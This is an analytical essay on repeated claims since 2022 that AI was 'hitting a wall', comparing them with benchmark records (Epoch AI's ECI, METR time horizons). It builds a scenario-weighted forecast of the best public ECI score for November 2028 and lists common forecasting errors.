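Critics have said several times since 2022 that AI was hitting a wall, and the best models have improved after each of those claims. Some critics were right that one method was giving smaller gains, but companies found other methods. Forecasts of very fast progress have also failed, some by decades. The record gives little reason to change the estimate of about 10% for a long stall, because a few years without a long stall are likely even if that estimate is correct.

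### Marcus and the limits of scaling

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known claim in his 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Researchers at OpenAI had found that language models improved steadily as they grew and trained on more text. Marcus replied that these "scaling laws" were only observations that might stop holding, and that they measured how well models predicted words rather than how well they understood. He thought deep learning might already be near diminishing returns, because larger models had begun to falter on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He believed trustworthy AI would need to combine neural networks with the explicit rules of logic and ordinary software.

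Marcus found some good examples of deep learning's failures in GPT-3. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a story in which someone pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying. Marcus also pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time. A program built on explicit rules beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

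The claim is hard to grade because Marcus gave no date or score that would prove him wrong. He had already written in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and said he had anticipated this in 2012. If he meant that larger models would soon stop getting better at reasoning, he was wrong. A year after the Nautilus essay, OpenAI released GPT-4, which scores about 13 ECI points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, almost a year's progress at the recent rate.

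Marcus told Communications of the ACM that he meant something narrower, and that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in May 2026, he credits much of the latest improvement to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers, and calls this a vindication of hybrid AI.

He has a point, since the mathematical proofs of 2026 relied on Lean to check each step. But language models, which are neural networks, did much of the searching, and companies taught them to reason through further training. If a neural network counts as a hybrid whenever it can run a program, nearly every leading system supports his view, and the claim no longer predicts much.

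### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024 several people in the industry said that larger models were bringing smaller gains. Hürriyet Daily News quoted Scott Stevenson, head of the legal AI company Spellbook, who thought that scaling on language data alone was bound to hit a wall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on X: "There is no wall." The blog Strange Loop Canon described the signs that worried people that December: OpenAI had delayed its Orion model, Anthropic's expected Claude 3.5 Opus hadn't appeared, and Google's chief executive thought the easy gains were gone.

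Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, made a more precise claim when he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference in December he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, and compared training data to fossil fuel, because there is only one internet. He thought researchers would have to find something else to scale, but he didn't predict that AI would stop improving.

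Results over the next year mostly supported his claim. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index. That was less than two points above the previous best model without reasoning training, and five points below o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason. Since September 2024 the best models overall have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's pretraining loss was also nearly flat for most of this period, but it fell quickly in 2026, so pretraining hadn't reached a permanent limit.

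The broader claim, that AI as a whole was slowing, was wrong at the time. Epoch AI later dated the speed-up in its index to April 2024, seven months before the reports. But the mistake was understandable. Between March 2023 and June 2024, the record score on the index rose only from 126.2 to 130.0, about three points a year. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and their strengths were easy to miss. Strange Loop Canon found o1 little better at coding than older models, even though o1 solved 83% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems and GPT-4o solved 13%.

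OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. The next day, major newspapers and magazines still carried headlines suggesting that progress was slowing, according to *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025). Its author, a freelance journalist, had predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, but changed his mind after seeing the reasoning models.

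### The reaction to GPT-5

Doubts returned in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore calls the launch disappointing, with marginal benchmark gains and many users preferring the old model. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted on release day that METR had measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the previous best model. At 80% success, the horizon rose only from 20 minutes to 25.

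GPT-5 was nevertheless close to the trend. It raised the ECI record by 2.5 points, two months after the previous record. In November Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the record by a similar amount, 2.8 points. Unlike GPT-5, it was received well, and Landymore credits the Gemini 3 launch with restoring some faith in the industry.

GPT-5's name probably explains much of the disappointment. People expected it to improve on GPT-4 as clearly as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. It did, gaining 24 points compared with 13 for GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released most of that improvement in o1 and o3.

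### The measured record

The next table, calculated from Epoch AI's scores, shows how much the ECI record rose in the 12 months before and after three of these episodes. It uses the record at the end of each month.

| Episode | Record at the time | Gain in the year before | Gain in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown reports, November 2024 | 136.6 | 10.4 | 16.4 |
| Sutskever's talk, December 2024 | 142.7 | 16.5 | 12.4 |
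| Reaction to GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 20.0 | 12.5 |

The record rose by at least 12 points after each claim that AI had hit a wall. It rose more slowly after the last two claims than before them, partly because the first reasoning models had made the earlier growth unusually fast. One-year gains also depend on when companies happen to release models.

Progress continued in the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September, and a chart by Globaia based on Epoch AI's data puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. If both scores are right, the record rose half as much in about two months as it usually does in a year. Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new results, so this comparison could be off by a few points. GPT-4 scores about 126 in Epoch AI's tables and 122 in Globaia's chart.

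Harder tests also showed large gains. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The best reasoning models solved a few percent of them when the test was released in March 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77% in February 2026. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 solved 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

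Some of the FrontierMath gain came from fixing the test. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI corrected errors in that share of all FrontierMath problems, which raised scores across the board. But the errors can't explain most of the gain. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 10% would have meant solving 17% of the rest.

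### Why time horizons have become hard to measure

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's time horizons grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, in rounded figures. The last figure has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

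ECI provides a rough check. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, growth of 14 points a year would mean the horizon doubles about every 130 days, close to the 131 days METR found from 2023 on. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 would imply a horizon of 24 to 38 hours, depending on which of METR's figures for GPT-5 we start from. METR couldn't have confirmed this with its older tasks, which gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

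A tenfold increase in the time horizon may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the easy range, so it is weak evidence against claims that progress slowed in 2024. The later growth is more impressive than it looks on METR's chart.

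In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin shares Naam's doubt that the tasks represent real work, because they involve no other people or AI agents and mistakes have only minor consequences. He also considers METR's sample of human testers too small and biased. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a poor measure of reliability, and notes that the older tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if the required rate were 80% or 95%.

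The record therefore rules out a general stall only on tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update.

### Claims that remain untested

Bengio's warning that AI could hit a wall hasn't been proven wrong, because he described a possibility and gave no date. In the same interview with The Guardian, he called a stall "an unlikely scenario" and expected progress to continue, which is consistent with giving a stall a probability of about 10%.

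Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the stronger claim that language models are the wrong design for human-level intelligence. He expects human-level intelligence to need "world models" trained on physical data as well as language. Language models could keep improving for years without refuting him, as long as they stay below human level in some important way.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Ethan Mollick defines AGI as a system as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard, but still finds areas where it falls well behind people. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* described a board-game test suggesting that AI struggles to learn from experience.

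Robotics results bear more directly on LeCun's argument about the physical world. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic says Fable 5.2 beat most specialised robot-control systems on a simulated two-armed robot and improved at robotics tasks it had never trained on. If outsiders confirm this, it would count against LeCun, though simulated tasks are easier than work in a real kitchen or on a building site. It will also be hard to settle who was right if human-level AI comes from a language model combined with other methods.

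A long stall could still be coming even if critics have been wrong about every wall since 2022. At the 2.9% yearly chance of a stall implied by AI's two past winters, the chance of no stall from March 2022 to November 2026 was 87%. At a yearly chance of 10%, it would still have been 61%. The failed claims should therefore lower the estimated chance of a stall only slightly.

### Forecasts that were too fast

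The most famous failed predictions of rapid progress date from the early decades of AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match. Simon was also far too early in 1965, when he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, as was Marvin Minsky in 1967, when he expected people to substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

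Minsky also made the opposite mistake of underestimating AI. When he and Papert proved the limits of simple neural networks in 1969, they also expressed doubts about more complex ones. Marcus himself calls those doubts "unduly pessimistic" in hindsight.

Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but expanded it city by city. A car that drove well on most roads could still fail in rare situations. Marcus describes a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road.

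Geoffrey Hinton made a similar error in 2016 when he said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. According to Marcus, AI hadn't replaced a single radiologist by 2022. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, and a system can do well on a test set without being reliable enough to work alone.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI systems matching the best human programmers by March 2027. One of its early milestones was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by the end of August 2025. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the best score had risen only from about 64% to 75%, roughly half the predicted gain.

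In February 2026 the team that wrote the scenario graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the programming milestone would take about 35 months instead of 23 and arrive in March 2028. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic could bring that date forward.

SWE-bench Verified may also have been a bad choice of milestone. In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of those 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If the faulty problems were impossible to pass, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, just below the forecast. Models could still score higher if they had seen the expected answers in training.

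In the report on the 2024 slowdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that extending the trend by eye suggested human-level AI by 2026 or 2027. That forecast is still open, and it looks plausible by Mollick's definition but not by one that includes physical work.

### How to recognise a stall

Forecasters can avoid some of these mistakes by deciding in advance what evidence would change their minds. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) did this by describing a slow and a fast future and listing signs that would show which one was happening. The following checks apply the same idea to an apparent stall.

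1. Find the test's real ceiling. Faulty questions can put it well below 100%, as they may have done on SWE-bench Verified. If the best models have flattened out close to the ceiling, wait for results on a harder test. FrontierMath Tier 4 reached this point in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

2. Compare the wait with earlier gaps between records. GPT-4 kept the ECI record for almost a year before Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it. From September 2024 to June 2026, a new record came every 53 days on average, and the longest gap was 104 days. Six months without a record would therefore be unusual. It would also leave the index seven points below its trend, while the margin of error between two recent models is about 4.5 points, if their errors are independent.

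3. Compare models a year or more apart. Each new version may improve only slightly on the last, especially if a company releases often. GPT-5 looked weak next to o3 but was far ahead of GPT-4.

4. Ask people with difficult problems. thezvi says that for most everyday purposes Fable 5.2 isn't noticeably better than Opus 5.5, although it set a new ECI record. Someone who uses AI to write emails may see no progress for years. Mathematicians or programmers who save their hardest unsolved tasks and give them to each new model have a better chance of noticing it.

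5. Check more than one method. A stall in pretraining isn't a stall in AI if reasoning training still brings gains. The indicators post expected rapid progress to need about one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models, preferably including a way for models to keep learning on the job. Several years without such a breakthrough would matter more if gains from existing methods were shrinking too.

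6. Find out whether companies have better models that they haven't released. A safety pause or a delayed launch can flatten public scores while research continues. OpenAI's unreleased models and METR's review of Anthropic both gave signs of progress that public tests had not yet shown. Also check whether the companies have cut their research spending.

7. Look separately at work that is hard to check, such as choosing research problems or learning from experience. METR's judgement tasks provide a starting point, but they are too new to show a trend.

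## Combining the steps into one forecast

This forecast is for the best public ECI score in November 2028. The four cases give scores of 178, 188, 204 and 234, and weighting them by illustrative probabilities gives an average of about 208. That average depends mostly on how likely the recent speed-up is to last, and much less on the chance of a stall.

### The starting score

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Epoch AI gave it a score of 174, five points above the previous record. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it behind Fable 5.2 on a different index, so 174 is a reasonable starting score for the forecast.

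Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in one edition of its index and 169 in another. In November it also changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. To stop such revisions from deciding the result, the forecast counts points gained over Fable 5.2 in whichever edition is current in November 2028.

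The starting score is also unusually high. A straight line through the 13 records that Epoch AI lists from September 2024 to June 2026 reaches about 168 by November 2026, which puts Fable 5.2 six points, or five months, ahead of the trend. This lead could be the start of a faster pace, or Fable 5.2 could be one strong release after which new records come more slowly. Epoch AI cautions that Fable's score is "just one data point".

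### Four cases

In the stall case, the record rises by 2 points a year. For this to happen, one obstacle would have to block both pretraining and reasoning training, or companies would have to agree on a long pause. The record would still rise slowly because companies could tune existing methods and let models work longer on each question.

In the slowdown case, it rises by 7 points a year, roughly what Whitfill and colleagues' model implies if research compute grows half as fast. The earlier projection is milder. In it, compute grows 2.5-fold in 2027 and twofold in 2028, about two thirds of the recent growth rate, which would mean 10 points a year if compute alone drives progress. For progress to slow to 7 points, compute would have to be scarcer than projected, or the gains from reasoning training would have to fade. Models without that training have gained only 6 points a year.

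In the trend case, the record rises by 15 points a year, close to its average since 2024. If compute growth slows as projected, other sources of progress have to make up the missing 5 points, and the most likely source is research by AI systems.

In the doubled case, the record rises by 30 points a year. For that to happen, public models would have to improve at the pace METR found inside Anthropic for two years. Under the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic, methods would have to become 45 times as efficient each year if training compute grew fivefold, or 90 times as efficient if it grew only 2.5-fold.

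| Case | Points per year | Record in November 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 2 | 178 | 5% |
| Slowdown | 7 | 188 | 20% |
| Trend | 15 | 204 | 45% |
| Doubled pace | 30 | 234 | 30% |

Based on AI's past winters, there is about a 6% chance that a stall begins within two years. Most such stalls would begin too late to keep the average gain over the whole period to 2 points a year. A stall that began after a year on trend, for example, would leave the record at 191, close to the slowdown case. But a long pause could also keep the record that flat, and ECI gained only about 3 points a year between March 2023 and June 2024 even though effort was growing. An estimate of 5% allows for all of this.

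The evidence for a 30% chance of a doubled pace is mixed. METR studied one company, and its estimate was uncertain. Doubling the pace would also require efficiency gains far above any published estimate. But the pace of ECI has nearly doubled once before, in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. The ECI record also rose about 21 points between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Fable 5.2, faster than the trend but well short of double. Someone who gives more weight to the efficiency calculation could reasonably choose 15%.

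### Why the average misleads

The average gain over two years is each case's gain multiplied by its probability:

0.05 × 4 + 0.20 × 14 + 0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 60 = 34.5

This puts the average score at 208.5, which is 4.5 points above the trend case and more than 25 below the doubled case. The standard deviation is 18 points, more than a year of progress at the trend rate. The average pace, about 17 points a year, reflects only uncertainty about whether the pace has changed and doesn't match the conditions of any case.

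A company that planned for 208 would be slightly early in the most likely case, but badly unprepared in the case that matters most for safety. If progress stalled, it would have bought far too many chips. It would do better to make a plan for each case and decide what evidence would make it switch plans.

An average also depends on the scale used. As a rule of thumb, METR's time horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, so the average gain of 34.5 points would multiply the horizon by about 120. Converting each case to a time horizon first and then averaging gives growth of about 1,260-fold, nearly all of it from the doubled case, where the horizon grows 4,096-fold. Both calculations are correct, so a forecaster who reports an average should also report the cases behind it.

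The median avoids this problem because it falls in the same case on either scale. Here it is the trend case, with a score of 204, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 188 and 234. These figures are coarse because the real pace could fall between two cases or change partway through. If the pace doubled for one year and then returned to trend, the record would end at 219.

### Which assumptions matter most

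The next table changes one assumption at a time. When one probability changes, the others keep their proportions to each other. The last column gives the chance that the record ends below 190, which in these cases means a stall or a slowdown.

| Change | Average score | Chance of ending below 190 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 208.5 | 25% |
| Start from the trend line, at 168 | 202.5 | 25% |
| Trend of 14 points a year instead of 15 | 207.6 | 25% |
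| Stall 15% likely instead of 5% | 205.3 | 33% |
| Slowdown 40% likely instead of 20% | 203.4 | 44% |
| Doubled pace 10% likely instead of 30% | 201.2 | 32% |
| Doubled pace 50% likely | 215.8 | 18% |
| Fast case is 1.3 times the trend instead of 2 | 202.2 | 25% |
| Fast case is 3 times the trend | 217.5 | 25% |

The average depends most on assumptions about the fast case. Varying the speed-up alone across METR's range, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, changes the average by 15 points. Tripling the probability of a stall lowers it by only 3 points, and the exact slope of the past trend, despite the attention it gets, hardly matters.

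The lower end of the forecast depends on the chance of a slowdown. Doubling that chance raises the probability of ending below 190 from 25% to 44%, while changing the speed of the fast case has no effect on this probability. Someone financing data centres should therefore first study the supply of chips, power and money, and someone preparing for dangerous abilities should first find out whether AI is speeding up its own development.

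The starting score matters more than its position in the table suggests, because it shifts every case by the same six points and will be the first assumption we can check against new data.

### Updating after a quarter

Over three months, the four cases predict gains of about 0.5, 1.75, 3.75 and 7.5 points. In the seven quarters to June 2026, the record's actual quarterly gains ranged from 2 to 6 points, based on figures from Epoch AI. First scores are also sometimes revised, as GPT-6 Astra's was. The update below therefore assumes a standard deviation of 3 points around each prediction.

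If the record rises by x points and a case predicts m, its new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(−(x − m)² / (2 × 3²))

Suppose the record rises 7 points by February 2027. The exponential is 0.56 for the trend case and 0.99 for the doubled case. Multiplying these by the old probabilities gives 0.25 and 0.30. The forecaster does the same for the other two cases, then divides each result by the total of all four so that the new probabilities add up to 100%. The table shows three possible quarters. Its last column is the record at that time plus the expected gain over the remaining 21 months.

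| Rise in the first quarter | Stall | Slowdown | Trend | Doubled pace | New average for November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 11% | 39% | 47% | 3% | 193 |
| 4 points | 3% | 19% | 58% | 20% | 206 |
| 7 points | 1% | 7% | 42% | 50% | 219 |

On this calculation, a quarter without a new record would nearly rule out a doubled pace but raise the chance of a stall only to 11%. That is probably still too high, because if Fable 5.2 was five months ahead of the trend, we should expect little or no gain in the first quarter even if the trend continues.

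A fast quarter may also reflect one large jump rather than a faster pace. thezvi says that without Anthropic's unreleased models, a reader could see the public models of 2026 as a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. If the pace had increased, the following quarters would have to be fast too.

Forecasters should rerun the update each quarter with the original probabilities and the total gain since November 2026. If they chain the quarters as if they were independent, they will count the same error more than once, because a score that is too high makes one quarter look fast and the next look slow. After a year, the trend and doubled cases are 15 points apart, while the error in the scores should still be about 3 points, so the data should come close to settling which case is right.

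### How published forecasts make the same choices

The best-known forecasts differ in how they treat inputs, feedback and stalls, and also in the event they try to date.

In 2020 Cotra published a forecast based on "biological anchors". She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 operations. Her highest was all the computation animal brains did during evolution, about 10^41. She then projected when somebody could afford the required amount. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. The original report assumed that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. That now looks much too slow compared with the 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues estimated.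 The report also left out the research that AI systems would do.

Davidson added that feedback in a 2023 model of AI takeoff, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model. His median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of mental work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. This is a duration, so it doesn't conflict with a forecast that the process will begin late.

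GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, also models the economy. In it, AI automates tasks, the extra output funds more chips and research, and investors decide how much to spend now for growth later. It resembles the models that economists use for climate policy. Users choose the settings, so GATE has no median forecast of its own. They can use it to explore what follows from a set of assumptions, but not to judge how likely those assumptions are.

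The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by the group that wrote AI 2027, mainly forecasts when an AI system will be able to do all of an AI company's coding. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate how capable such a system must be, allows growth in inputs to slow, and treats choosing good experiments as a separate skill. It predicted full automation of coding about three years later than the group's earlier model did, mainly because it projected less help from AI before that point.

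The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts for forecasts and leaves them to weigh feedback, shortages and pauses themselves. In results published in 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 and 28% to one of slow progress. Of these forecasts, the panel's is the closest to the four cases above. However, its rapid scenario includes AI that independently develops cures for cancer, and a record ECI score of 234 would not show that AI had done so.

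Metaculus has two popular questions about general AI. The first requires a single system that passes a conversation test, does well on school and language tests, and learns an old video game. The second requires a system that passes a harder conversation test, answers questions at an expert level, writes programs, and controls a robot to assemble a model car from instructions. In December 2024, the median forecast for the second, harder question was 2031. Slow progress in robotics could delay that date even if progress on text and code were faster than forecast.

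| Forecast | Event | Research by AI systems | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution | Left out | About 2050 (2040 in her 2022 update) |
| Davidson, 2023 | From 20% to 100% of mental work | Included | About 3 years |
| GATE, 2025 | Automation of tasks across the economy | Through spending on research | None |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | AI does all coding at an AI company | Included | About 3 years later than the group's earlier model |
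| Expert panel, 2025 | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | Left to judgment | None (28% slow, 23% rapid) |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | One system passes four tests, including a robotics task | Left to judgment | 2031 |

Averaging the dates in the last column would be a mistake, because they are answers to different questions. Progress can look ahead of or behind even a single scenario, depending on the measure. thezvi reads METR's review of Anthropic as showing progress several months ahead of AI 2027, while Naam finds reality far behind it. AI 2027 implied that by July 2026 AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take people 11 hours, but in OpenAI's own research that month, the task length at that success rate was about 15 minutes. Both can be right, because thezvi's comparison concerns how fast models improve and Naam's concerns how much research they can finish without help.

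### Common errors and how to spot them

1. Counting the help of AI systems twice. The rise of 21 points in the year to November 2026 already includes whatever AI contributed to research. A forecaster who doubles it to allow for AI's help gets 42 points a year and a record of 258 in 2028. The sign is a growth rate from recent data multiplied by a speed-up from the same months. The cure is to apply the speed-up only to a rate from before it began.

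2. Treating spending as effort. If a company triples its compute budget while a dollar buys 49% more computing, it gets about 4.5 times as much. If rents rise 20% instead, it gets 2.5 times as much. When Whitfill and colleagues converted OpenAI's spending into computing power, they had to guess which chips it used, how busy they were and what they cost. The sign of this error is a dollar figure that enters the calculation with no price correction and no deduction for chips that serve customers.

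3. Extrapolating a saturated test. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, and where the curve is steep, a small rise in ability takes models from low scores to nearly perfect ones. Saturation can also distort a combined index. In Epoch AI's formula, no finite ability gives a score of exactly 100%, so perfect results have to count as slightly less. With a = 1, a score of 99% puts ability 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that this choice affects the new index. The sign is a trend that relies on tests where the best models score above about 95%.

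4. Assuming that nobody will pause on purpose. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* openly excludes a deliberate pause from its slowest scenario, but many forecasts do so without mentioning it. A six-month pause would lower the trend case from 204 to 196.5. The sign is a slowest case that contains only technical and financial limits. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that this is already out of date.

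5. Reading a score as the date of a specific ability. From the 5-point rule, Naam calculates that GPT-5.6 Sol should complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time, 16 times the length OpenAI found in its own research that July. The tasks differ, so the gap isn't a clean measurement, but it is too large to ignore. A single score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering, while its 170 in mathematics set a record. The sign is a sentence that attaches a job to an index value, such as "at 200, AI will replace programmers". To forecast an ability, use tests of that ability, and check them against results from the workplace.
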